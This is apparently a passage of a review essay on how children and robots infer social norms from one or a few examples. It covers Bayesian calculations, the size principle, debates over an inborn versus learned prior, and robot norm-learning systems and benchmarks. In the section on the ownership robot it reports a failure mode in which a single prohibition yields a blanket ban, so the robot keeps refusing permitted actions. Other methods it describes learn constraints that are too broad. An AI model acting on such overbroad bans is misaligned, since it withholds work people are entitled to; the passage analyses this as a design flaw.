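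There is much better evidence that children limit a rule's scope than that they gradually weaken it. Several experiments found that three-year-olds hold back from protesting when a rule doesn't apply, but the evidence for gradual weakening at that age rests mainly on the result for one puppet out of five. Protest is also a poor way to distinguish the two, because a child will sit quietly while Henri lifts the board whether she doubts that the rule covers him or doubts that there is a rule at all. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to vary both the violator's group and the number of earlier deviations in the same experiment.

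The experiments would also have to start from a single unlabeled act more often. The follow-up with the bracelets did, and found that children limited the rule to their own group. None of these experiments showed a child one such act with one board and then gave a puppet a different board, or the same board in another room. Such a test would be the closest parallel to the example of the nurse and the cup, where the robot has seen one tray and must decide what to do about the next.

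## One demonstration as probabilistic inference, and where the prior comes from

A robot that has watched a nurse put one cup on the left of one tray has to work out whether there is a rule and, if so, which trays it covers. The nurse's act can be some evidence of a rule, but it is usually no evidence of the rule's scope.

### Working out the odds

Suppose a tray has four places for a cup. The robot compares the hypothesis that there is a norm to put cups on the left, N, with the hypothesis that there is no norm about cups. Bayes' rule gives the odds of a norm after the nurse has acted:

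P(N | left) / P(no norm | left) = [P(left | N) / P(left | no norm)] × [P(N) / P(no norm)]

The robot multiplies its prior odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the act if there is a norm divided by its probability if there is none. If there is no norm, and the robot has no information about this nurse's habits, each of the four places has a probability of 0.25. If there is a norm, people mostly follow it, so the left has a probability of 0.9 and the other three places share the remaining 0.1. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.9 / 0.25, or 3.6. This raises a prior probability of 0.1 for the norm to 0.29, and a prior of 0.5 to 0.78, so whether the robot concludes that there is probably a norm depends on its prior.

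Now a second nurse puts a cup on the right. Under the norm, this had a probability of only 0.033, so the odds that there is a norm fall to about an eighth of what they were. The confident robot's probability of a norm drops from 0.78 to 0.32, which is lower than before it had seen anyone. A single dissenter also led many children to drop or replace a rule.

If the nurse bumps the tray and the cup slides to the left, the robot learns nothing about whether there is a norm. An accidental slide is equally likely to end on the left with or without a norm, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the posterior equals the prior.

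The demonstrator's manner, such as seeming to recognize the objects or to be inventing a use for them, is further evidence with its own likelihood ratio. Suppose nurses place a cup confidently 80% of the time when they are following a norm and 40% of the time when they aren't. A confident manner then doubles the odds that a nurse is following one, and a hesitant manner (20% against 60%) divides them by three.

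| What the robot sees | Odds multiplied by | From a prior of 0.1 | From a prior of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cup slides to the left by accident | 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| A nurse puts the cup on the left | 3.6 | 0.29 | 0.78 |
| She does so with assurance | 7.2 | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| She does so hesitantly | 1.2 | 0.12 | 0.55 |
| One nurse puts it on the left, another elsewhere | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.32 |

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the cues are independent under each hypothesis. In the suction-cup experiment, children probably took the adult's various signs of familiarity as evidence of one fact, that he knew the objects. A learner who counted each sign separately would be too confident. Hesitation can also change how much evidence the act itself provides. A nurse who doesn't know the norm can't be following it, so her choice of the left is no evidence about the norm. Her hesitation alone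 lowers a prior of 0.5 to 0.25, whereas counting her choice as well would raise it to 0.55.

### A norm about the left, or a norm about something

The example makes the demonstration look more informative than it usually is, because the robot already had a hypothesis about the left before the nurse arrived. A robot new to the setting is more likely to start with only the hypothesis that some norm about cups exists. Suppose it gives that hypothesis a probability of 0.5, divided equally among the four places, or 0.125 each. After the nurse's act, the probability of the norm requiring the left rises to 0.45, and the combined probability of the other three norms falls to 0.05. The probability that there is no norm stays at exactly 0.5.

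So the robot has learned what the norm is if there is one, but the probability that there is one has not changed, because the nurse was just as likely to choose the left under "no norm" as under "some norm about cups." If a second nurse also chooses the left, the probability of some norm rises to 0.76, because two nurses are more likely to agree if they follow a norm than if each chooses on a whim. If the same nurse chooses the left again, the probability rises much less, since a personal habit would also explain that.

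A three-year-old who objects to Max after one demonstration cannot have become confident that a rule exists from the movement alone. Either the adult's manner suggested a rule, or the child already expected one. In the junk experiments, the adult's manner gave little evidence of a rule, so the child's confidence must have come mostly from the prior.

### Norms and desires together

"No norm" in the calculation lumps together everything else that might move a nurse, including a liking for cups on the left. Tan and Ong separate desires from norms. In their model a diner has a desire D₁ and takes an action A₁, returning the tray or leaving it. If the diner leaves it, a bystander with a desire D₂ may respond with an action A₂, a request to return it. One norm, N, influences both people. In its fullest version the model amounts to

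P(N | A₁, A₂) ∝ P(N) × Σ P(D₁ | N) P(A₁ | D₁, N) × Σ P(D₂ | N) P(A₂ | D₂, N)

where each sum runs over whether that person has the desire. Each desire appears in one sum, but N appears in both, so an observer can pool evidence about the norm from several people.

Tan and Ong tested the model on 200 American adults, using the tray story and another about littering. Some participants estimated how common the norm and the desires were and how people would act on them. Tan and Ong used these estimates to set the model's parameters, then compared its inferences about the norm with those of participants who had been told what people did. The average correlation was 0.94. Participants thought the norm less likely once the diner had left the tray, but more likely again if the bystander objected.

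The match is less impressive than it looks, because in the tray story a model with desires and no norms correlated with people's judgments just as well as the full model (0.944), and a version in which norms work only by changing what people want did better (0.981). The full model did best only for littering. Many participants were also nearly certain of the norm before anyone had acted, so they could learn little from a compliant diner. Similarly, in the cup example, a robot that starts with a prior of 0.9 gets no higher than 0.97. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how people learn from violations and rebukes than of how they learn from a single act of compliance, and Tan and Ong recommend repeating it in a setting where people have no idea what the norms are.

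### Agents that assume norms are shared

Ninell Oldenburg and Tan Zhi-Xuan, the Tan of the cafeteria study, gave simulated agents the assumption that one set of norms binds nearly everybody. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, each agent takes it that the others know these norms and follow them while pursuing their own interests. It revises its belief in each candidate norm ν as it watches:

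P_{t+1}(ν) ∝ π(a | h, s, ν) × P_t(ν)

Here π is the probability that the others would take actions a in situation s, after history h, if ν were the only norm. The observing agent finds this probability by planning: it works out how good each action would be for someone who follows ν, and treats better actions as more likely. Leaving apples behind to clean a river is hard to explain by self-interest, so seeing another agent do it is strong evidence for a norm about cleaning.

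In the main test, a newcomer watched three experienced agents in a world with orchards and a river that got dirty. The experienced agents followed five of 68 candidate norms. The newcomer started out thinking each norm unlikely and accepted one when its probability reached 0.95. After 300 steps it had accepted 83% of the norms in force, whereas earlier methods without explicit rules had needed millions of steps. But only 32% of the norms it had accepted were in force. When the experienced agents followed a single norm, only 6% of the norms the newcomer accepted were in force.

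Neither a low prior nor more evidence protected the newcomer from accepting false norms. With five norms in force, the share of accepted norms that were real fell from 47% a quarter of the way through to 32% at the end. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan found two main causes. The newcomer never saw anyone move while the river was more than 55% dirty, because the others always cleaned it before then, so it concluded that moving in those conditions was forbidden. It also judged each candidate norm independently. A rule about a river that is 30% dirty could account for all the cleaning it saw, but it also accepted an overlapping rule about 40%. Both causes are faults in the likelihoods, which is why watching for longer made the problem worse.

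The newcomer also missed a real norm. The farmer agent had to pay its cleaner in apples but often couldn't catch up with the cleaner, so the newcomer tended to conclude that no such duty existed. People don't usually conclude that an obligation doesn't exist just because it is hard to meet.

In another experiment, three agents started with no existing norms. Each assumed that the others were following norms, tried out possible ones, and treated the others' trials as evidence. They eventually agreed on a set of norms, many of which served no purpose. If everyone in a group expects norms and acts on that expectation, a norm they wrongly believed to exist can become real.

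### Why one example leaves the scope open

Suppose the robot in the care home gives 0.5 to there being no norm, 0.1 to a norm about this resident's tray, 0.3 to a norm for this dining room and 0.1 to a norm for the whole home. All three norms apply to the tray in front of the nurse, so under each of them her act had a probability of 0.9. Afterward they stand at about 0.16, 0.47 and 0.16. Every one of them has grown by the same factor, and the dining-room norm is still three times as likely as either of the others. For any two scopes s and s′ that both include the observed case,

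P(N_s | left) / P(N_s′ | left) = P(N_s) / P(N_s′)

The same result holds for the people, places and times a norm might cover. A robot that becomes more confident in a rule therefore also becomes more confident in its broadest version, even though it has seen no evidence for breadth. To learn the rule's scope, it needs an observation that the hypotheses predict differently, such as a cup on the right in the next dining room. The three-year-olds who mostly let Henri, the puppet with the other bracelet, lift the board had never seen anyone from his group handle it, so they too must have been relying on what they already expected about groups and rules.

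### The size principle

One example can carry information about scope if somebody picked it because the rule covers it. Imagine that an unseen die comes up 1, 1, 3, 2, 1, 2, 4 and 1. A four-sided or a ten-sided die could have produced these rolls, but a ten-sided one would probably have shown a higher number by now. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2020), in *When in Rome, do as Bayesians do*, use this example to explain the size principle, which favors the smallest hypothesis that fits. If n examples D come at random from the cases that hypothesis h covers, then

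P(D | h) = [1 / size(h)]ⁿ

The eight rolls favor the four-sided die by about 1,500 to 1. The first roll by itself favored it by only 2.5 to 1.

Suppose a trainer wants to show the robot the cup rule and picks a tray at random from those the rule covers. The rule covers one tray if it applies only to this resident, 20 if it applies to the dining room and 100 if it applies to the whole home. If the trainer picks this resident's tray, the narrowest scope becomes much more likely. Given the priors above, and assuming there is a rule, the probabilities are 86% for the resident, 13% for the dining room and 1% for the home. On an ordinary round, the nurse makes the same movement but serves whichever tray comes next, and would have served it whatever the rule's scope, so the relative odds of the scopes don't change.

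Perfors (2014) states that, in word learning, the principle applies only when someone who knows the concept draws the examples from it. Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011) likewise include the learner's assumptions about the source of the data in the likelihood, including whether a helpful teacher chose it. Teaching cues could therefore affect how far a child generalizes, because she can use them to infer how the example came about.

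People follow the size principle only loosely. Fernbach (2006), in *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, found that they followed it more often when told that the examples came from the category itself, but not consistently. In five word-learning experiments, Lewis and Frank confirmed that people are sensitive to how a teacher picked the examples, though the effect was smaller than in the original study.

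Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023) ran the closest test with norms in *Rational learners and parochial norms*. They showed 480 adults an island where two invented peoples, Hibbles and Glerks, lived together and some members of each group wore ribbons. A video identified four ribbon-wearers, all from the same group, as breaking a rule. Participants then judged whether a ribbon-wearer from the other group was breaking it too. If violations come at random from everyone the rule covers, four in a row from a small minority would be a suspicious coincidence under an island-wide rule.

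| Size of the group with the violations | Adults who extended the rule to the other group | Prediction for a learner with no initial preference |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of the island | 28% | under 1% |
| 50% | 39% | 6% |
| 80% | 48% | 29% |

Adults responded to group size, but they extended the rule far more often than the principle allows, and so did children. Among 120 five- to eight-year-olds, the seven- and eight-year-olds took group size into account much as adults did, while the five- and six-year-olds mostly judged the rule to be broad whatever the size. Partington and colleagues conclude that people start with a bias toward broad rules. They add that a learner who applies the size principle needs some such bias, since otherwise the best hypothesis would always be that the rule covers only the observed cases.

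Adults' preference for broad rules may be much weaker than the comparison with an ideal learner suggests. If we treat the percentages as probabilities, as Partington and colleagues do, a prior that explains the answers would have to favor the broad rule by about 240 to 1 for the smallest group, 10 to 1 for the middle group and about 2 to 1 for the largest, so no single prior fits all three. Participants who had no bias, but counted the four violations together as about 0.6 of an independent example, would have extended the rule 28%, 40% and 47% of the time, almost exactly as observed. Perhaps they gave the violations so little weight because they saw that the video had simply gone through one group and stopped. Some preference for breadth probably exists, since adults were readier to generalize when the island held only one people (71% applied the rule to an unfamiliar newcomer).

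The five- and six-year-olds seem at odds with the three-year-olds who excused Henri, perhaps because those three-year-olds belonged to one of the groups and the adult had deliberately marked the difference between the groups. Partington and colleagues note that their own participants learned only the names and looks of the Hibbles and Glerks.

### How people come to expect rules about acts

A rule can also be broad or narrow in what it forbids. "Don't let there be litter" forbids everything that "Don't drop litter" does, and it also forbids walking past a wrapper or otherwise failing to prevent litter. *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) argues that the size principle explains why people usually learn the narrower sort. If all the violations a child hears about are things people did, rather than things they failed to prevent, the rule about acts is the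 smallest hypothesis that fits them, and the same likelihood, [1 / size(h)]ⁿ, favors it.

In their experiments, people saw sample violations of unfamiliar rules and then judged new cases. *Learning social rules* (2016), a blog post about the work, reports that participants who had seen someone cause a bad outcome extended the rule to other acts and outcomes of the same kind, but not to people who had failed to prevent such an outcome. The post calls this rational because a learner does best not to generalize a new concept too far. Ayars and Nichols (2017) report in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* that a single violation was enough.

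The size principle alone can't explain such fast learning. If the broader rule covers twice as many cases, one example favors the narrower rule by only two to one. Anyone who settles the matter after one violation must already have expected a rule about acts. Ayars and Nichols trace this expectation to what the philosopher Nelson Goodman called an overhypothesis, a belief about what kind of hypothesis tends to be true. Someone who has opened many bags of marbles, each all one color, will be confident about the color of the marbles in a new bag after drawing one. In the same way, people who have learned many rules, most of them about acts, expect the next rule to be about acts.

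May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, finds the approach convincing as far as it goes but points out that many everyday wrongs are omissions, such as unpaid debts and missed apologies. A theory of moral learning has to explain how people acquire those broader rules too. The studies are also a limited model of the child watching the suction cup, because their participants are told that someone broke a rule and only need to work out what the rule is. May reports Nichols's suggestion that the way people are taught leads them to assume that whatever no rule forbids is allowed. The three-year-olds who told Max not to lift the board apparently assumed the opposite, perhaps because they had seen what to do and not what to avoid.

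### An evolved expectation or a learned one

An overhypothesis is a strong prior that comes from experience. A three-year-old's expectation that acts follow norms may also come from experience, or it may be part of human biology.

The philosophers Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich made the best-known case, in the 2000s, that norm learning has a biological basis. As Heyes describes it, they proposed that humans inherit one mechanism that detects signs of a norm, infers its content and stores it, and another that makes people want to comply and to punish those who don't, while culture supplies the norms themselves. They argued that norms exist in all societies and affect matters as basic as food, status and the choice of a mate. They also argued that children grasp norms early and without lessons, and that people obey them even when they have nothing to gain, such as when they tip in a restaurant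 they will never visit again. On this view, natural selection has set the child's prior, and perhaps also the kinds of rule she can consider.

In Tomasello's theory, by contrast, humans evolved to form shared goals and commit themselves to joint activities, and children come to understand norms by taking part in these activities. Heyes therefore classes the theory as constructivist, separate from Sripada and Stich's. It suggests that children start with inherited social motives and come to expect norms by doing things with other people.

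Heyes accepts that norms are important and universal but denies that humans inherit any mechanism specifically for them. Children learn what others do, reward and punish through general learning processes that many animals share. Explicit thinking about rules, which Heyes calls a "cognitive gadget", comes later. Children build it through conversation and correction, drawing on reasoning and their understanding of other minds.

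Sripada and Stich's weakest argument is the one from early development. By her third birthday, a child has spent years among people who correct her. Partington and colleagues cite research showing that parents rarely spell out moral rules to young children and mostly say things like "no!" and "don't!" These corrections are plenty for learning that there is often a right and a wrong way to do things, which is all the prior needs to contain, though nativists can reply that they are too little to learn subtle rules from. The argument that people obey norms even when they have nothing to gain is better, though a habit that began with rewards can persist after the rewards stop.

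Heyes also questions what it means for a child to have a rule in her head that nobody has written or spoken. The Bayesian models don't resolve this, because they describe what a learner would conclude if she were weighing N against its absence, and a good fit to her behavior doesn't prove that she is. *The early development of the normative mind* (Paulus and Schmidt) summarizes research that gives some reason to doubt it. Shtulman and Phillips (2017) found that preschoolers had trouble telling events that violate norms from events that are merely irregular, and judged some physically unlikely events to be immoral. If a child's idea of "wrong" still overlaps with "not how things go", a model that assigns separate probabilities to a norm and a regularity draws a sharper distinction than she does.

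### Infants and other cultures

Evidence from babies might settle where the prior comes from if it showed that they expect norms before they have had much chance to learn any. In *Preverbal infants’ understanding of social norms*, Köster and Hepach (2024) showed cartoons to 11-month-olds. One character did something arbitrary, such as knocking two balls together. Another copied it, and the first responded happily. A third character then did either the same thing or something else, and the first two either welcomed the newcomer or angrily turned away.

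The infants' pupils, which widen with surprise, grew larger when the pair rejected a character that had conformed or welcomed one that hadn't. This pattern accounted for about 18% of the variation that other factors did not explain (p = 0.019). The infants did not look longer at the surprising outcomes, although Köster and Hepach had predicted they would.

The result suggests that infants connect acting like others with approval, which would help them use a scolding as evidence of a norm. It doesn't show that they infer a norm from one act, since they had seen two characters do the same thing and one approve of the other. It also doesn't show that the infants thought the third character ought to conform, because they may only have been predicting how the pair would react. Köster and Hepach mention this possibility but prefer the interpretation that infants implicitly understand norms.

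Eleven months is also long enough for infants to learn such expectations from smiles and frowns. They may even have learned them from the cartoons, since every one began with a copied act and a happy response. That could explain why infants were surprised when the pair rejected a conformer, but it less easily explains why they were surprised when the pair welcomed a nonconformer. The effect was absent in the control cartoons, where objects moved by themselves, but each infant saw only one control cartoon of each type. The study is good evidence that some of the ingredients are present early, and it fits either theory of where they come from.

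Paulus and Schmidt describe a study by Roberts and colleagues (2017) in which Chinese children, like American ones, disapproved of individuals who departed from what their group usually did. Younger Chinese children disapproved especially strongly. Gampe and Daum (2017) found that bicultural three-year-olds' reactions to broken game rules were related to their parents' cultural values. Experience seems at least to adjust how strongly children react. However, families share genes as well as values, and a child may react more mildly because she is politer, not because she is less sure of the rule.

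In *The social learning and development of intra- and inter-ethnic sharing norms*, Lew-Levy, Maurits and colleagues (2026) studied two peoples who share villages in the Republic of the Congo: the BaYaka, who forage, and the Bandongo, who fish and farm. Children and adults decided how much to share with members of their own group and of the other. The researchers expected children to learn the norms for their own group first, but children's choices came to match those of adults in middle childhood for both groups, probably because these children see the two peoples deal with each other all the time. Bandongo adults mostly said they had learned the norms through instruction, and BaYaka adults that they had learned by watching and imitating.

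These children took years to arrive at their communities' sharing norms rather than picking them up at a glance. Both theories allow for that, because both say that culture supplies the content of norms. They differ over where children's readiness to suspect a norm comes from, and Lew-Levy and colleagues did not measure that readiness. The villages they studied would be a good place to measure it. If experience sets the prior, young children who grow up mainly watching others should respond differently to a single unexplained act from those who grow up with more instruction. If biology sets it, the difference should be small.

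For now, the evidence that children everywhere come to care about conformity fits an inherited prior, and the variation in how much they care fits learning. The case for learning seems firmer to me, because experiences that all children share could also produce a universal tendency, whereas a fixed prior could not produce the variation.

### Building the prior in or letting a machine learn it

If Sripada and Stich are right, a child's prior contains the results of a long process of selection, and a robot has no equivalent. Its designers would have to specify what kinds of norm it can consider and how likely each one is before it sees anything. They could inspect and correct this prior, but they would have to guess how many of a care home's routines are rules, and a prior that suits one home may be wrong for the next.

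Heyes's account is more encouraging for machine learning, but it implies that a robot would need more than silent demonstrations. Children learn what to expect partly by hearing people object, being corrected themselves, and talking about what went wrong. A robot that had seen a million cups put down without comment would learn a lot about where people put cups but little about how often anyone minds where they go. On Tomasello's view, even hearing the objections might not be enough unless the robot also took part in activities and others held it to them.

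But engineers don't have to copy the origin of the human prior. They can hand-code some of what children learn, or have a robot learn some of what children inherit. An overhypothesis combines hand-coding and learning, because designers supply the kinds of hypothesis and the robot learns how common each one is. Suppose staff have told the robot that rules govern one in ten of the ways they handle crockery and nine in ten of the ways they handle medicine. When it sees a nurse put a cup in one of four places, the calculation gives a probability of 0.09 that a rule requires that place. For a pill box in one of four places, the probability is 0.81. The robot could learn about scope in the same way, by counting how many earlier rules covered one resident, one room or the whole home.

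Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest using a large language model as the source of the prior. Such a model is trained on many complaints, instructions and etiquette guides, so a robot could use it to infer on its first day that pill boxes are more likely than cups to have rules. This prior would reflect care homes in general, though, and the staff would still have to tell the robot about their own care home.

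## How robots learn norms from one or a few examples

People can remove much of a robot's guesswork about a single act by telling it what they forbid. *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots* (Tan, Brawer and Scassellati, 2018) describes a robot that learned ownership norms this way. The robot, a two-armed Baxter, had to collect or throw away the objects in its workspace without taking anything it shouldn't. Tan later co-wrote the cafeteria and orchard studies.

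Each of the robot's norms is a rule that forbids an action under certain conditions. For example, "forbid trash if ownedBy any" means the robot must not throw away anything that belongs to someone. Other conditions concern an object's color or location. The robot assumes it may do anything that no rule forbids.

The robot is often unsure who owns an object. If it is 75% sure that a wallet belongs to someone, the rule about trash applies to the wallet with a probability of 0.75, and the robot leaves the wallet alone if that probability is above a threshold the user has chosen. It estimates ownership from people's claims and from each object's position, color and recent handling.

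### Rules that people put into words

Tan and colleagues say that the robot is capable of "one-shot learning", meaning that it can adopt a whole rule that a person states in words. It can also generalize from examples, which are permissions that a person gives for particular objects, such as "Don't throw this wallet away." It does not watch someone handle an object and work out whether a norm explains what they did, which Tan and colleagues leave to future work. Its rules apply only to the robot itself, so they are not agent-neutral.

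Four procedures update the rules, depending on what the person has told the robot.

| Instruction | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| "Don't pick up this mug." | Searches for a rule that forbids picking up this mug but forbids few objects it may pick up |
| "You may pick up this mug." | Finds the rules that wrongly forbid it and cuts an exception out of them |
| "Don't touch my things." | Narrows the rule to spare objects it may already touch, then adds it |
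| "You may touch blue things." | Narrows the permission to avoid known prohibitions, then cuts it out of the existing rules |

The robot narrows stated rules because people leave out details that seem obvious. Someone who says "Don't touch my stuff!" may mean only that the robot shouldn't touch it while they are using it. But they almost never mean that the robot shouldn't touch anyone's stuff, so the robot doesn't broaden stated rules.

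### One forbidden mug

The robot has much less information when someone forbids a single object without giving a reason. Suppose it has no rules yet, and a nurse tells it not to pick up a red mug, which it knows belongs to a resident. The robot looks for new rules whenever its current ones conflict with more than 10% of the permissions and prohibitions people have given it. Its empty set of rules conflicts with the only instruction it has received, so it starts a search.

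The search begins with an empty rule, "forbid pickUp", which has no conditions and so covers every object. The robot then looks for conditions that would exempt objects it may pick up. But nobody has told it about any such objects, so the empty rule makes no known mistakes for a condition to correct. Tan and colleagues describe nothing else that would favor a narrower rule, so the robot could well conclude that it must not pick up anything. Favoring rules with more conditions would avoid this result, but it would give the robot no basis for choosing ownership over color.

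The nurse then tells the robot that it may pick up a second red mug, which belongs to nobody.

| Candidate rule | Known mistakes after the first mug | Known mistakes after the second |
|---|---|---|
| forbid pickUp | 0 | 1 |
| forbid pickUp if isColored red | 0 | 1 |
| forbid pickUp if ownedBy any | 0 | 0 |
| forbid pickUp if ownedBy the resident | 0 | 0 |

The robot now needs a description that fits the second mug but not the first. Both are red, but only the second has no owner, so the robot exempts unowned objects from the ban. The rule becomes "forbid pickUp if ownedBy any". A single counterexample has therefore narrowed a ban on picking up anything to a ban on picking up people's belongings. The robot still can't tell whether the rule covers everyone's belongings or only this resident's. To settle that, the nurse would have to let it pick up someone else's mug.

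In one demonstration with the real Baxter, people forbade it to pick up three blocks that had owners, then allowed it to pick up one that didn't. The robot inferred that it shouldn't pick up anything that belonged to someone, and refused to pick up another owned block.

The 10% threshold makes a counterexample less effective the later it comes. If people had forbidden nine mugs before allowing one, only one of the ten cases would conflict with the ban. That is not more than 10%, so the ban would stay. The robot would pick up the allowed mug, because it also checks a list of permissions for individual objects, but it would keep refusing all the others.

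Tan and colleagues added the threshold because a surprising instruction can mean either that the robot is missing a rule or that it is wrong about who owns the object. They would have preferred to weigh both possibilities with Bayesian inference, but they had no principled way to set a prior over rules. Without such a prior, a robot can end up with a rule like the blanket ban.

### How well the ownership robot learned

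In simulation, Tan and colleagues gave the system 20 colored blocks. Three people owned five each, and the other five had no owner. The hidden rules forbade throwing away anyone's blocks, picking up one particular person's blocks, and collecting red blocks. The table shows how often the learned rules correctly predicted whether the robot was allowed to perform an action on a block, averaged over 100 trials.

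| What the robot knew about ownership | Permissions for all blocks | For half | For a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | 99.5% | 94.5% | 78.7% |
| Uncertain | 88.9% | 84.2% | 76.1% |

Assuming that everything was allowed would have been right 58.3% of the time. Given permissions for a quarter of the blocks, the system often learned rules that differed considerably in meaning from the real ones, even though most of its predictions were correct. A quarter was five blocks, so the experiment did not test what the system learns from one block.

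In another test, the system had to collect or throw away all the blocks except where a rule forbade it, and it was corrected after every mistake. It made an average of 6.3 mistakes on each task. A system that never learned a rule would have made 8.75 when collecting and 15 when throwing away. When nobody corrected it, the system recorded its prediction as right, so a block it had moved without complaint became an example of an allowed action. These examples would help prevent the robot from learning a blanket ban if it acted before anyone forbade anything. Once it had learned such a ban, someone would need to notice that it was failing to act, which the test guaranteed but a busy care home might not.

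The real Baxter learned more from one instruction when the person gave a reason. It was throwing away a red object when the object's owner said, "No Baxter, that's mine!" The robot interpreted this as a rule, a permission for that object, and a claim of ownership. It correctly predicted that the other red objects belonged to the same person, so it left them alone as it continued clearing the workspace.

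### Norms tied to places

In *What am I allowed to do here?*, Ayub and Wagner (2020) limited each norm to a kind of place. Their humanoid robot, Pepper, visited ten locations on a university campus: two each of bathrooms, classrooms, libraries, offices and kitchens. Pepper filmed each location and guessed what kind of place it was, and the experimenter then typed in the right answer. Pepper recognized four of the five kinds of place as new when it first saw them, and correctly identified the second example of four of the five.

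At each location, Pepper asked up to three yes-or-no questions about whether it could do things such as walk, watch or talk loudly. It stored the answers using Dempster-Shafer theory, which represents uncertainty as an interval. The lower bound measures how strongly the evidence supports a claim, and the upper bound measures how plausible the claim remains. An interval of [0, 1] means there is no evidence and [0.5, 0.5] means the evidence is evenly balanced, whereas an ordinary probability of 0.5 could mean either.

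Pepper treated a single answer as conclusive, although an interval would be a good way to represent how little one example shows. One "yes" set the interval to [1, 1] and one "no" set it to [0, 0], so an answer about one library made Pepper certain about every library. The experimenter said that Pepper wasn't allowed to talk quietly in the first library but was in the second, and the interval went from [0, 0] to [0, 0.5]. One answer each way should support both possibilities equally, but this interval still gives no support to the idea that Pepper may talk.

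Linking norms to places is a sensible way to limit their scope, and three-year-olds also confine a game's rules to the table where people play it. But Ayub and Wagner chose the boundaries in advance. Pepper couldn't learn that a rule holds in one kitchen but not another, or for visitors but not staff. It also didn't act on the norms it had learned, a step Ayub and Wagner left for later work.

### Norms inferred from what people avoid

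Inverse constrained reinforcement learning is closer to the child's problem because the machine learns from what people do. The method assumes that the demonstrator's reward is already known. If the demonstrator passes up a more rewarding option, the machine infers that the option is forbidden.

An early version is by Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. For a route ξ that a set of constraints C allows, the probability that the demonstrator takes it is

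P(ξ | C) = e^R(ξ) / Z(C)

where R(ξ) is the reward for the route and Z(C) is the sum of e^R over all allowed routes. Forbidden routes have a probability of zero. The method treats all possible constraints as equally likely beforehand and looks for those that make the demonstrations most probable.

Suppose a nurse can carry a tray through the middle of the dining room, for a reward of 3, or go around by the window or the wall, for a reward of 1 either way. She goes by the window. The probability of this choice is 0.11 if nothing is forbidden, 0.5 if only the middle is forbidden, and 1 if the middle and the wall are both forbidden. The best explanation of this one trip is therefore that both other routes are forbidden.

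*Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a general problem, where the learner forbids everything the expert did not do. One remedy is to penalize the learner for each thing it forbids. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes several methods that favor minimal constraints to avoid this problem. In the dining room, forbidding the middle improves the fit to the demonstration far more than forbidding the wall does, so a moderate penalty would leave only the middle off limits.

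Kim and colleagues address this problem by using demonstrations of different tasks. If the nurse walks along the wall to fetch napkins, the wall can't be off limits. But identifying a constraint exactly can take many tasks. Their sufficient condition requires as many distinct expert policies as there are combinations of situation and action, or 80 for a room with 20 positions and four possible moves. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) reduces the number of demonstrations needed by choosing starting points and goals that should be especially informative.

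These methods work best when the demonstrator gives up an easier option to follow the norm. If the nurse could put a cup on the left or right of a tray with equal ease, a method that looks for better alternatives can't learn anything from her choosing the left. It can learn from the adult's use of the suction cup, because lifting the board looks easier. A robot that assumes he only wanted the block in the gutter would infer that lifting was forbidden. But it would reach the same conclusion with the same confidence if he simply liked suction cups, because it takes his reward as given.

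The robot may also learn something that isn't a norm. Scobee and Sastry give the example of a car that never goes above 100 km/h because of a speed limit and never accelerates above 4 m/s² because its engine can't. Their method treats both as constraints, although a driver can break only the speed limit. The method also rules out any constraint that even one demonstration breaks, so a single careless nurse could prevent the robot from learning a real norm.

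The learned constraint can also be systematically too broad. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, prove this for a driver who avoids trees. The driver also avoids every combination of position and speed that makes hitting a tree inevitable, so the learner can't distinguish the tree from this larger danger zone using the demonstrations. It learns the larger zone, whose size depends on how the demonstrator's vehicle handles. A light robot that learned from nurses pushing heavy carts might therefore keep farther from people than it needs to.

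*Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) presents a system that learns constraints without anyone breaking a rule during training. The system learns from demonstrations how the robot moves, then generates similar behavior that would have earned more reward and treats it as forbidden. In simulations, it recovered constraints better than earlier methods that also learn from fixed data. But it assumes that the demonstrations are close to the best possible within the rules. If a nurse demonstrating a task overlooks a permitted shortcut, the system treats the shortcut as evidence of a prohibition.

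### Norms from pretrained models

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest taking a prior from a language model. Vision-language models, which learn from large collections of text and images, could supply the same kind of prior. Two benchmarks test how much this helps.

*EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,853 questions about first-person videos of everyday situations. In one, a hiking partner is stuck in the mud, so the norm of helping conflicts with the need to stay safe. For each question, a model chooses the most appropriate of five actions and the best justification for it. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, got both right 53.7% of the time, compared with 92.4% for people. Rezaei and colleagues attributed more than 70% of the errors they examined to reasoning about norms and less than 25% to misperceiving the scene.

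These models are now old, but newer ones also struggled to act on norms that nobody had mentioned. *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro as planners in 550 simulated scenes. In one scene, the planner had to reach a trash bin across the road and could get there with or without the crosswalk. The planners reached their goals in 67.4% of trials but followed the relevant norm in only 24.7%. A general reminder, such as to follow traffic rules, raised compliance to 43.9%, and stating the specific rule raised it to 63.8%.

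So the planners have probably learned many of these norms but don't apply them while pursuing a goal. Further tests support this. Gemini 3 Pro followed the norm in 21.6% of scenes without help, and in 67.1% when it received a written description of the relevant objects and people. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the planner has more trouble with identifying what matters in a scene than with the norm itself. However, some of the descriptions hinted at the norm. For example, the one about a friend's bedroom told the planner to consider whether it should go in.

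Some of the low scores may also reflect how the planners interpreted the task. No planner washed the dishes without a cue, but the instruction was only that they were hungry and wanted to eat the bread on the table. Each planner determined when it had finished, so it could reasonably stop after eating.

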